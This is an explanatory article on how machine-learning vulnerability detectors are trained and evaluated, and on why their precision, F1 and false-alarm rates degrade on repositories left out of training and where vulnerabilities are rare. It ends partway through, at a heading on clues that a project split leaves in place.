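# Learned software vulnerability detectors on unseen repositories: generalisation and false-positive rates

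## How learned vulnerability detectors are built, and what changes in a new repository

A learned vulnerability detector is a machine-learning model that marks the parts of source code likely to contain a security flaw, such as a missing length check that lets an attacker write past the end of a buffer. Researchers train most of these models on flaws that open-source projects have found and repaired. How useful a detector is on a project absent from its training data depends on how many flaws it catches there and how many harmless functions it flags.

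Mock, Forrer and Russo (2025), in *Cross-Domain Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vulnerability Detection on Open & Industry Data*, describe AI-DO, a vulnerability detector they built into the release pipeline of Würth Phoenix, an Italian software company. The company's main product for business customers includes a PHP codebase of more than 2.2 million lines, and a security expert reviews changes before release. When a developer opens a pull request (a proposed code change put up for review), AI-DO runs a model on every function that the change adds or modifies and comments on the pull request about those the model flags. The model was trained on 21 popular open-source PHP projects and on no Würth Phoenix code.

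### Where the training examples come from

A detector of this kind needs thousands of labelled functions, and most datasets derive the labels from past fixes. Many records in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, a public list of disclosed flaws, lead to a fixing commit, the code change that repaired the flaw. A script fetches the affected source files from just before and just after that commit and splits them into functions. If the commit changed a function, the script labels the old version "vulnerable" and the new version "harmless". It also labels as harmless any functions in the same files that the commit didn't change.

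*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with an invented file, `file.c`, that contains the functions `ham`, `spam` and `egg`. A security patch changes only `ham`. The dataset then gains the old `ham` as vulnerable, and `spam`, `egg` and the new `ham` as harmless.

Applying the rule at scale yields large collections. In *DIVERSEVUL*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) crawled two security-issue sites and collected 7,514 commits from 797 C and C++ projects, which contained 18,945 vulnerable functions. They removed commits that had introduced a flaw instead of fixing one, partly by dropping links from comments that contained the word "introduced" and partly by hand. In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) use the same method for Java but filter more, discarding commits that only change tests, formatting or code structure.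 They also add harmless methods from the same file, from elsewhere in the same project and from unrelated projects.

Labels taken from fixing commits can be wrong. A fixing commit often changes functions that had nothing wrong with them. A function is labelled harmless if no recorded fix has touched it so far, so it can carry that label for years until someone finds a flaw. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) addresses this by tracking what was known at each date. For Würth Phoenix's detector, Mock and colleagues instead labelled the training functions with alerts from two existing rule-based tools, Semgrep and SonarQube. The model therefore learned to reproduce those alerts rather than to find the flaws that maintainers later had to repair.

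### Kinds of detector

Graph neural networks work on the structure of a program. ReVeal, Chakraborty and colleagues' model, first turns a function into a code property graph. The nodes are pieces of syntax, and the edges record which statement can run after which and where one statement uses a value that another produced. Each node starts as a list of numbers representing its type and code. The network updates every node with information from its neighbours, adds the nodes up into one vector for the whole function, and passes that vector to a classifier. The advantage of the graph is that it directly connects statements that share data even when they are far apart in the code, such as a line that moves a pointer and a much later line that frees it.

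Fine-tuned code models treat the function as text. CodeBERT, the model inside AI-DO, has 125 million parameters. Microsoft researchers pre-trained it on 2.3 million functions in six programming languages by hiding words and having the model fill them in. Detector builders then continue the training on labelled functions. The six languages don't include C or C++, although most vulnerability datasets consist of C and C++. These models also accept only a fixed length of input, typically 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), and drop the rest. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) observed in *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* that the dropped part sometimes contains the flaw.

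Large language models can take the same role after fine-tuning. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to output a label instead of text. A user can also skip the training and put the question in a prompt. Some tools combine a trained detector with a prompted model. One is DeepVulGuard, an editor extension that Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) tested with Microsoft developers in *Closing the Gap*. It uses CodeBERT to raise alerts, then asks GPT-4 whether each flaw is real and shows the developer only those that GPT-4 confirms.

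An unseen project is a repository that contributed no code to the detector's labelled training data. Every project is unseen to a prompted model in this sense, because the model has no labelled training data. But its general training may well have included the repository, the CVE record and the fix. Szolnoki and Antal therefore separate the flaws in their test set that were published before each model's training cutoff from those published after it.

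Agents search a whole repository. General coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code take an instruction, open files, run text searches and decide at each step where to look next. More specialised systems fix part of the search in advance. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several. RepoAudit starts from a list of risky points in the code and has a language model follow calls from function to function until it reaches a dangerous operation. IRIS has the model name the functions through which untrusted data enters a project and those where it could do damage, then inserts both lists into ready-made queries.

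Those queries belong to CodeQL, a static analyser, which checks code against written rules without running it. CodeQL searches a database built from the code for conditions such as "user input reaches a command that the operating system executes". Semgrep matches patterns against the syntax of the code. An engineer can read such a rule, see why it fired and correct it, but cannot do the same with a learned detector, whose rule is spread over millions of parameters. A learned detector can, however, pick up patterns that nobody has written down. Some systems combine the two approaches. IRIS uses a language model together with CodeQL, and AI-DO is a learned detector that uses labels from Semgrep and SonarQube.

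### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most trained detectors give each function a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score is above a threshold, commonly 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more vulnerabilities but also produces more false alarms.

Each decision about a labelled function has one of four outcomes. In the old version of `file.c`, where `ham` is vulnerable and `spam` is harmless, flagging `ham` is a true positive and missing it is a false negative. Flagging `spam` is a false positive, and leaving it unflagged is a true negative. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless functions that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable.

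The threshold doesn't have to be 0.5, and several evaluations set it according to how much checking people can do. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the widely used PrimeVul dataset, proposes VD-S, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when its false-positive rate is capped at a fixed level, such as 0.5%. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) ranks functions by score and counts how many of the vulnerable ones fall in the top tenth, as if a reviewer had time to check only that tenth.

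All of this requires labels, which exist only in a test set. In the usual experiment, the model receives one function at a time and the researcher compares its answer with the label; *From Lab to Reality* (2025) is a recent example. When a tool scans a project, it has to decide where to look, and nobody can calculate recall because the number of flaws in the code is unknown. People can still read the warnings, or a sample of them, and count how many are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore run both kinds of test: one on 265 known vulnerabilities, to see what the tools miss, and one on 24 current projects or parts of projects, to see how many of their warnings are wrong.

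A detector that classifies one function at a time also lacks information that the answer may depend on. In the DeepVulGuard trial, the tool flagged a C# function that redirects users to a web address read from a database, because an attacker might control the address. The developer knew that only the company's own systems could write to that database. That fact is not in the function's text, and training on similar functions would not supply it.

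### Three ways to divide the data

An experiment has to hold back some labelled functions for testing, and how it chooses them determines which real situation the result speaks to.

| Split | How the labelled functions are divided | Deployment it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Shuffled, without regard to project or date | A company trains on its own labelled code and scans more code from the same projects and years |
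| Project | Each project goes wholly into training or wholly into testing | A company buys a finished detector and runs it on its own repository |
| Time | Older commits for training, newer ones for testing | A team trains a detector today and keeps using it on next year's code |

The random split, often 80% for training and 10% each for tuning and testing, is the easiest to make and the most favourable to the detector. It can put one function in the training set and another repaired by the same commit in the test set. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) prevents this by keeping only one function per fixing commit, and it also separates whole repositories. A random split also lets a model train on flaws discovered after the ones in its test set. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) criticises this because a detector in use must learn from past flaws to find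 future ones.

For the project split, Chen and colleagues chose 95 projects at random and excluded them from training. They argue that this is the normal case in practice, since people want to run a detector on a new project whose vulnerabilities nobody has labelled yet. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection* uses a smaller version of this test, training on the video library FFmpeg and testing on the machine emulator QEMU. A single pair is easy to set up, but the result may depend as much on how similar the two programs are as on the detector.

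Time splits use different dates. PrimeVul splits by commit date, while Szolnoki and Antal split by the date the CVE record was published, training on records from before 2023 and testing on those from July 2023 onwards. Commits are usually older than the records that describe them, so the two methods can put the same flaw in different sets.

A project split cannot replace a time split, or vice versa. A project split can still train on code written years after the test code, and *From Lab to Reality* points out that a good result on such a split does not show that a model can detect vulnerabilities disclosed later. A time split usually leaves the same large projects in both the training and test sets. It can also change the mix of test data. When *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) moved a training window forward through its data, the share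 of test commits from unseen projects grew and the share of vulnerable ones fell. Ievtushenko and colleagues try to separate the effects of changes that a new customer's code brings all at once. They withhold complete projects first, then flaws disclosed in 2024 from what remains, and then unfamiliar kinds of fix.

### What differs from one repository to the next

The most concrete difference is in the functions each project writes for itself. Textbook C code allocates memory with `malloc` and releases it with `free`, but FFmpeg uses `av_malloc` and `av_freep`, and parts of the Linux kernel allocate messages with `nlmsg_new`. Li and colleagues describe a kernel memory leak in which a function allocates a message with `nlmsg_new` and returns on one branch without releasing it. A detector can find this leak only if it treats `nlmsg_new` as an allocator, and the call is in a file of more than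 17,000 lines. Unfamiliar sanitising functions can cause false positives. If a project passes all user input through its own sanitiser, a model that has not learned what the sanitiser does may flag every query that uses the sanitised input. Static analysers have the same problem, but an engineer can add the missing function to the rule.

Projects also differ in how they name variables, report errors, order checks and split work between functions. These conventions don't make code safe or unsafe, but they do make a project's code recognisable. If most of the vulnerable examples in a dataset come from a few projects, a model can learn to recognise those projects instead of the flaws. Chen and colleagues suspect that models overfit to such idioms, and Steenhoek and colleagues list style, language features and naming as likely causes. Some early detectors replaced variable and function names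 with neutral ones such as VAR1 and FUNC1, mainly to limit the vocabulary, but this also removes some of what identifies a project.

The mix of vulnerability types also differs between repositories. C programs suffer from memory errors that Java largely prevents, while Java web applications are prone to injection attacks and unsafe file paths. A model trained only on C programs has had little chance to learn these Java vulnerabilities. The mix also changes over time. *Two Views, One Fix* (2026) reports that in PrimeVul's time split, out-of-bounds writes make up less than 7% of the training samples but more than 16% of the test samples.

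Finally, repositories differ in prevalence, the share of functions that are vulnerable. In the data behind *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, among functions that a detector first encounters in the following period, about 4% are vulnerable in Linux and about 11% in the encryption library OpenSSL. For the Würth Phoenix data, Mock and colleagues ran the same two analysers on all the code, and these marked about 24% of the functions in the popular open-source projects as vulnerable but under 10% of those in the company's own code. A model learns the share of positives in its training data along with the patterns. A model trained on data where a quarter of the functions were positive will tend to score the company's code too high, so a threshold of 0.5 will flag too much of it.

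## Accuracy, precision and false-positive rate when vulnerabilities are rare

A detector's alerts become less trustworthy as vulnerabilities become rarer, even if it catches the same share of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. Half of its alerts may be real in one repository and only one in eighty in another where vulnerabilities are rarer, because a small share of a very large number of harmless functions can far outnumber the few vulnerable ones.

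### How prevalence sets precision

Take a repository of N functions and write π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate (FPR). The repository contains πN vulnerable functions, and the detector flags a share R of them, which makes πRN true positives. It also contains (1 − π)N harmless functions, and the detector flags a share F of those, which makes (1 − π)FN false positives. Precision is the true positives divided by everything flagged. N cancels, leaving

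precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. Dividing the true positives by the false ones gives the odds that an alert is real, which separate into a part that depends on the repository and a part that depends on the detector:

odds = π / (1 − π) × R / F

If a detector's recall R is twelve times its false-positive rate F, an alert multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by twelve. Starting odds of 1 to 12 become even, but odds of 1 to 999 rise only to 12 to 999, a probability of about 1.2%.

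Solving the first formula for F gives the false-positive rate that a detector needs to reach a target precision P:

F = πR(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

At 50% precision, the false-positive rate is πR / (1 − π). Since recall R is at most 1, a detector needs a false-positive rate no higher than roughly the prevalence π for half its alerts to be correct.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports an example from outside software security. One detector had a precision of 100% and 91% on two pools of data in which most items were true cases, but 18.3% on a third pool, where only 10.5% of items were true cases. Treating precision as a fixed property of the detector would have predicted about 95.5% for the third pool. The precision formula gave 17.7%, but the calculation used that pool's own prevalence and recall, so the close match mainly confirms the arithmetic. It doesn't show that a vulnerability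 detector will keep its recall and false-positive rate on a new repository.

### One detector on 20,000 functions

The best model that Chen and colleagues trained in 2023 was NatGen, which has 220 million parameters and was pre-trained to turn deliberately awkward code back into code that a developer might write. They fine-tuned it on their own dataset merged with five earlier ones, 523,956 functions in all, of which 41,377 (7.9%) were labelled vulnerable. On a random split, NatGen had a recall of 43.25% and a false-positive rate of 3.47%.

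The table applies those two rates to a repository of 20,000 functions at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Vulnerable functions | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9% | 1,580 | 683 | 639 | 52% | 47% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| 1% | 200 | 87 | 687 | 11% | 18% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 9 | 693 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 96.5% | 99.9% |

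As prevalence falls, the number of false alerts hardly changes, because nearly all the functions in every row are harmless, but the number of real alerts drops sharply. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to go through about 700 alerts to find 9 vulnerabilities, and the detector would have missed another 11. Chen and colleagues drew the same conclusion about their model, noting that a project can contain tens of thousands of functions and that few analysts would work through hundreds of false positives.

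Nobody knows the true prevalence of vulnerabilities in a real repository, or a detector's recall there. The 7.9% prevalence is almost certainly too high for a complete codebase, because most of the datasets in the mixture include only files that a fixing commit touched. The 1% and 0.1% rows are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly precision falls as vulnerabilities become rarer.

At 0.1% prevalence, the inverted formula gives a false-positive rate of about 0.043% for 50% precision. This is about 80 times lower than NatGen's rate and would allow about 9 false alerts in the whole repository. A precision of 80% would allow only two. Better recall would help much less. If NatGen found all 20 vulnerable functions and kept its false-positive rate, its precision would rise from 1.2% to 2.8%.

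The example also favours the detector, because both rates come from a random split and the model's recall was far lower on projects left out of training.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers met this problem earlier in intrusion detection, the automatic search of a computer system's logs for signs of attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) develops an argument first published in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999). The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of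 being ill.

Axelsson imagines a small computer installation with a few dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If the detector examines records in groups of ten, it processes 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even if it detects every intrusion, its false-positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-positive rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only to 58%. With perfect detection, raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces the share to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector's usefulness is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms rather than to recognise attacks.

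The conclusion depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also compared his requirement with published test results. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever departs from normal behaviour, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while some systems that searched for known attack patterns came close to the target. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand.

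Axelsson's numbers don't apply directly to source code because he assumed a prevalence of 2 in 100,000, fifty times lower than the lowest in the table above, and so required a much lower false-positive rate. But two of his side points apply to code unchanged.

When vulnerabilities are rare, the absence of an alarm gives a reviewer little new information. In his scenario, it almost always means that nothing is wrong, but that was almost always true anyway. Likewise, in the 0.1% row of the table, about 1 in 1,700 of the functions that NatGen leaves unflagged is vulnerable, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

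The other is what he calls the unit of analysis, the amount of data that counts as one case. If the 20 vulnerable functions are in 20 different files out of 1,000, prevalence is 0.1% by function and 2% by file. A false-positive rate is therefore meaningful only with its unit, and a rate per function can't be compared with a rate per file or per line.

### What accuracy and F1 hide

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, equals πR + (1 − π)(1 − F). This is the average of the detector's success rates on vulnerable and harmless code, weighted by how common each is. When vulnerabilities are rare, nearly all the weight falls on the harmless code. In the table, NatGen's accuracy therefore rises from 92.3% to 96.5% as vulnerabilities become rarer, while its precision falls from 52% to 1.2%.

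A detector that never flags anything is right about every harmless function, so its accuracy is one minus the proportion of vulnerable functions. On Chen and colleagues' merged dataset, its accuracy is 92.1%, slightly below NatGen's 92.30% but higher than that of nine of the eleven models they trained on all their data. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a similar example with 100 positives among 10,000 items. A screening model that finds 80 of the positives has an accuracy of 94.9%, compared with 99.0% for a rule that finds none.

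Accuracy is still useful for checking a paper's other numbers. Baygin and colleagues rearrange the formula above to calculate a test set's prevalence from its reported accuracy, recall and false-positive rate. NatGen's three figures give a prevalence of 7.9%, which agrees with the dataset's published counts.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is less misleading than accuracy when vulnerabilities are rare, because a detector that never flags anything scores zero. *Beyond the Data* (Lekeufack Foulefack, Djifack and Marchetto, 2026) puts the share of public vulnerability datasets that are imbalanced at about 90% and recommends F1, precision and recall over accuracy. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* rejects F1, arguing that it combines misses and false alarms into one penalty when the practical difficulty is mostly false alarms.

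Detectors with the same F1 can raise very different numbers of false alerts. NatGen's F1 in the 7.9% row is 47%. A hypothetical detector that caught all 1,580 vulnerable functions and raised about 3,500 false alerts would have the same F1, as would one that caught only about 490 and raised no false alerts. A small team could use the second right away, but would probably switch off the first because of its false alerts.

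F1 also ignores harmless code that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Baygin and colleagues fix the counts at 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false positives, then vary the number of true negatives from zero to 10,000. The false-positive rate falls from 100% to 0.1%, while F1 stays at 0.900. F1 doesn't favour users who need few misses either. In another of their simulations, a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. The threshold that maximises F1 has the highest cost of the five they compare, at 473.5 cost units per 1,000 cases, against 274.0 for a threshold set to reach 95% recall.

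### Comparing test sets with different prevalence

Precision and F1 both fall as vulnerable functions become rarer, so neither can be compared across test sets without adjusting for prevalence. Prevalence differs widely among the common vulnerability datasets. By the counts in Chen and colleagues' paper, about 46% of the functions in Devign, a dataset drawn from FFmpeg and QEMU, are labelled vulnerable. In PrimeVul's test set, the figure is 2.7%. If NatGen's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its F1 would be about 59% at Devign's prevalence and 32% at PrimeVul's. A reader who saw only those two scores might wrongly conclude that the model had failed to generalise.

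High-prevalence test sets also make weak detectors look good. Flagging every function gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence. On Devign, this gives an F1 of about 63%, higher than the F1 NatGen's rates would give. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the F1 from flagging every function falls to 0.2%.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from true and false positives and negatives, has the same weakness. Lekeufack Foulefack and colleagues also recommend it. When Baygin and colleagues hold recall at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10% and lower the prevalence of vulnerabilities from 50% to 0.1%, the coefficient falls from 0.704 to 0.074, F1 from 0.842 to 0.016 and precision from 0.889 to 0.008.

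*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes choosing a reference prevalence and recomputing precision and F1 as if every test set had it. This means multiplying the number of false positives by π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)), where π is the test set's prevalence and π₀ the reference. If prevalence changes from 7.9% to 0.1%, the multiplier is about 86. NatGen's 639 false positives become about 54,800 for the same 683 true positives, and its precision becomes 1.2%, as in the table. The method assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so it removes only the effect of prevalence. If one test set also contains harder code than the other, the effect of that difference remains, and this is what a study of generalisation is meant to measure.

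### ROC curves and precision–recall curves

Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves and precision–recall curves show how a detector performs at every threshold. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. Researchers usually summarise it by the area under the curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall, and is commonly summarised by average precision.

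Neither axis of the ROC curve depends on prevalence, so the curve looks the same however rare vulnerabilities are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show the effect on precision using one point on a simulated ROC curve, where recall is 50% and the false-positive rate is 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, that point gives 500 true and 160 false positives, so about three-quarters of the alerts are correct. With 10,000 negatives, it gives 500 true and 1,600 false positives, so only about a quarter are correct and the precision–recall curve drops.

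ROC plots also make low false-positive rates hard to tell apart. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, NatGen's false-positive rate of 3.47% lies about 3.5 millimetres from the left edge. The 0.043% it would need at a prevalence of 0.1% lies about 0.04 millimetres from the edge, which is less than the thickness of the printed line. Nearly all the area under the curve comes from thresholds that produce too many false positives for scanning a large repository.

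Classifiers can rank differently by area under the ROC curve than by area under the precision–recall curve. Saito and Rehmsmeier tested five programs that search for one type of gene on 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the largest area under the ROC curve, at 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder. MiRFinder had the largest area under the precision–recall curve, at 0.106, compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. None of the five was good enough to be trusted without checking, which would not have been clear from the ROC results alone.

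ROC curves do not depend on prevalence, so they are suitable for comparing how well a detector ranks vulnerable code above harmless code in two repositories. Precision–recall curves are misleading for this comparison. Baygin and colleagues give the same scores to a balanced test set and to one with 1% positives. The area under the ROC curve is 0.866 for both, while average precision drops from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower figure is still far above the 0.01 or so that random ranking would give, so the detector's ranking remained informative.

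*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision and recall for rare events, but warns that they mislead if the test set contains an inflated share of positives, as most vulnerability datasets do. It advises reading ROC curves only up to a false-positive rate that people could handle.

### A fixed limit on false alarms

The Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, is the share of vulnerable test functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag no more than a fixed share of harmless ones. The paper sets that limit at 0.5%. Lower scores are better. A detector can do much worse on VD-S than its F1 suggests. On BigVul, an older dataset, CodeBERT had an F1 of 62.88% but a VD-S of 81.77%.

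In a repository of 20,000 functions, a false-positive rate of 0.5% allows about 100 false alerts (92 if 7.9% of the functions are vulnerable). That is a seventh of what NatGen would produce and perhaps manageable for a security team, but it doesn't guarantee useful precision. With 20 vulnerable functions, a detector that found all of them and raised 100 false alerts would have a precision of 17%. A detector with a VD-S of 90%, roughly what fine-tuned models scored on PrimeVul, would find 2 of the 20 among about 102 alerts.

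The limit r on the false-positive rate is adjustable, as *From Generalist to Specialist* (Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2024) notes when adopting the measure for classifiers that each look for one type of vulnerability. For a repository with a prevalence of 0.1%, the inverted precision formula suggests a limit at or below 0.1% if half the alerts are to be real. But a stricter limit needs a larger test set. PrimeVul's has 25,216 harmless functions, so a limit of 0.5% allows 126 false positives and one of 0.04% allows about ten. With 1,000 harmless functions, 0.04% is less than one false positive, and the result would depend on the score of a single function.

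VD-S also requires a score that can be compared with a threshold. A prompted language model that answers only yes or no has one fixed combination of recall and false-positive rate, and that false-positive rate may exceed the limit. A threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 0.5% on a labelled test set may not do so in a new repository, where the user has no labels to reset it.

### When a "false-positive rate" is a false discovery rate

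The false-positive rate is the share of harmless units that the detector flags, while the false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of its alerts that are false. In the 0.1% row of the table, NatGen raises 693 false alerts on 19,980 harmless functions, a false-positive rate of 3.47%. It raises 702 alerts in total, which gives an FDR of 98.8%.

Researchers can usually calculate precision, but not a false-positive rate, for a tool that scans a repository and returns a list of warnings. A function classifier labels every function, so a researcher who has the correct labels can count the harmless functions it classified as harmless. An agent or a static analyser reports only the problems it found. One warning may concern a single line and another a path through six functions, so there is no natural count of the places where the tool could have raised a false warning but didn't. A researcher can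 create one by assigning every warning to the function that contains it, but the resulting false-positive rate depends on that choice. This method also requires treating every function without a known flaw as harmless, although some "false" alerts may be flaws that nobody had yet found.

*Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 25% for Xint, a commercial scanner that uses language models. The vendor's researchers take the most severe findings of a scan, try to build a working demonstration of each flaw, and divide the number of failures by the number tried. They failed on 3 of 17 findings (18%) in OpenSSL, 4 of 21 (19%) in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF documents, and 6 of 27 (22%) in the database PostgreSQL. These are false discovery rates, because the denominators are alerts. If a function classifier run on 20,000 harmless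 functions had raised the same 3 false alarms as in OpenSSL, its false-positive rate would be 0.015%.

The confusion can put the vendor at a disadvantage. A buyer who compares Xint's 18% with NatGen's 3.47% might think NatGen is more accurate, although nearly 99% of NatGen's alerts would be false at a prevalence of 0.1%.

Xint's OpenSSL scan produced 411 findings, but the 18% false-positive rate covers only the 17 rated critical. Leano acknowledges that errors may be spread unevenly across severity levels, so the rate for the other 394 could be much higher. The samples are also small. Across the three scans, 13 of 65 findings (20%) failed demonstration. The Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from about 12% to 31%, so the true rate could exceed the advertised 25%. It could also be lower, because a failed demonstration doesn't prove that the code is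 safe.

The false discovery rate is one minus precision, so it also depends on prevalence, and it doesn't measure missed vulnerabilities. A tool that reports one real vulnerability and misses fifty others has a false discovery rate of zero. The rate can also change between two scans of the same repository even if the tool stays the same. If maintainers fixed the 9 real vulnerabilities among NatGen's 702 alerts and a second scan flagged only the same 693 harmless functions, the false discovery rate would be 100%.

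## Experiments that test detectors on projects left out of training

Detectors usually miss most of the vulnerabilities in projects left out of their training data, including many that the same kind of model catches when the data is split at random. The drop in F1 ranges from a few points to nearly the whole score. Nearly all the models in experiments from before 2025 had fewer than 250 million parameters. More recent experiments include language models with billions of parameters, and their scores fall too.

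### One model, two test sets

In their 2022 study of nine detectors, Steenhoek and colleagues tested each model on functions from projects seen in training and on functions from projects left out. They used BigVul, which holds about 189,000 C and C++ functions from 310 projects. For the left-out test set, they took every function from randomly chosen projects until they had at least 10,000. They shuffled the rest, kept 10,000 functions for tuning and another 10,000 for the seen-project test set, and trained on the remaining 158,000 or so. They repeated this five times with different left-out projects.

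F1 was lower on the unseen projects for every model, by 0.11 on average and by 0.32 in the largest case. Both scores come from the same trained model, so differences in training can't explain the gap. Random variation is also unlikely to explain the average gap, because F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.029 when the team retrained models on another dataset with different random seeds. But the team reports the comparison only in F1, so it is unclear whether the models lost recall or precision, and whether vulnerable functions were rarer in the unseen projects.

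The team also tested whether variety in the training data helps. They trained one set of models on 76,000 functions from Chrome alone and another on 76,000 functions from about 50 other projects. Five of the six models had a higher median score after training on Chrome. But the comparison may favour Chrome, because the test functions came from a random sample of BigVul, about 40% of which is Chrome code, and the team describes removing the test projects only from the varied training set.

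### Ninety-five unseen projects

In a larger 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues merged five earlier datasets covering 638 projects and randomly chose 95 of the projects for testing. They trained 11 kinds of model twice, once on the remaining projects and once with their own DiverseVul data added.

None of the 22 models (11 architectures, each trained with and without DiverseVul) reached an F1 of 12% on the unseen projects, and the weakest scored 2.2%. On a random split, the same architectures had scored between 29.8% and 47.2%. Adding DiverseVul raised the unseen-project score of ten architectures, in CodeBERT's case from 6.17% to 11.94%, although it had done little for the best models on the random split. Giving vulnerable functions more weight in training raised one small model's score to 17.21%, the paper's best result on unseen projects.

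The table shows how the individual measures changed for NatGen, the model used in the earlier calculations. The last three rows are calculated from the published rates.

| NatGen | Random split | Unseen projects |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 43.25% | 6.35% |
| Precision | 51.81% | 17.38% |
| F1 | 47.15% | 9.30% |
| Accuracy | 92.30% | 95.49% |
| False-positive rate | 3.47% | 1.14% |
| Prevalence in the test set | 7.9% | 3.6% |
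| Share of all functions flagged | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Recall divided by false-positive rate | 12.5 | 5.6 |

On the held-out projects, NatGen's accuracy and false-positive rate both improved, but it became much worse at finding vulnerabilities. This happened because it flagged a smaller share of both vulnerable and harmless functions. The published percentages fit a test set with 898 vulnerable functions, of which NatGen caught 57 while raising 271 false alerts. Its accuracy rose because the held-out projects contained a larger share of harmless functions and it flagged very few of them. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 96.4% accurate, which is more accurate than any of the 22 models.

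On unseen projects, NatGen's recall and false-positive rate both fell, as they would if a user raised the threshold. But raising the threshold normally makes the remaining alerts more reliable, and NatGen's became less reliable. An alert multiplied the odds that a function was vulnerable by 12.5 on the random split and by only 5.6 on unseen projects. So besides flagging fewer functions, the model was worse at telling vulnerable code from harmless code.

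### How much of the precision loss comes from the detector

NatGen's precision fell by 34 points on the held-out projects, but vulnerable functions were also less than half as common there, which alone would have lowered precision. The precision formula can show how much of the fall this explains. Chen and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their tables contain the numbers it needs.

Solving the formula for prevalence gives about 3.6% in the held-out test set, compared with 7.9% in the random split. If prevalence had stayed at 7.9% while recall fell to 6.35% and the false-positive rate to 1.14%, precision would have been

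0.079 × 0.0635 / (0.079 × 0.0635 + 0.921 × 0.0114) ≈ 32%

The change in the detector therefore lowers precision from 52% to 32%, and the lower prevalence of vulnerabilities lowers it further to 17%, so the detector accounts for 57% of the loss. This split depends on which change is applied first. If the lower prevalence is applied first, precision again falls to about 32%, but the detector then accounts for only 42% of the loss.

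Working in odds avoids the problem because the two factors multiply. The odds that an alert was real fell by a factor of 5.1, the product of 2.2 from the detector and 2.3 from prevalence. About half of the loss is therefore due to the detector's failure to generalise.

Lost recall, which doesn't depend on prevalence, accounts for nearly all of the fall in NatGen's F1 from 47% to 9.3% on unseen projects. At the original prevalence of 7.9%, its unseen-project rates would still have given an F1 of 10.6%.

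Other architectures failed in different ways. T5 Base, a model pre-trained on general web text, found only 5.68% of the vulnerable functions in unseen projects, down from 37.17%, but its alerts were slightly more informative than before. The graph network ReVeal still flagged 11.58% of harmless functions, and its precision of 5.67% was barely above the share of functions that were vulnerable. The two models have almost the same F1 scores, 9.73% for T5 Base and 8.67% for ReVeal, but in a repository of 20,000 functions with 20 vulnerable ones, T5 Base would raise about 84 false alerts and find one vulnerability, while ReVeal would raise about 2,300 false alerts and find four.

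### Clues that a project split leaves in place

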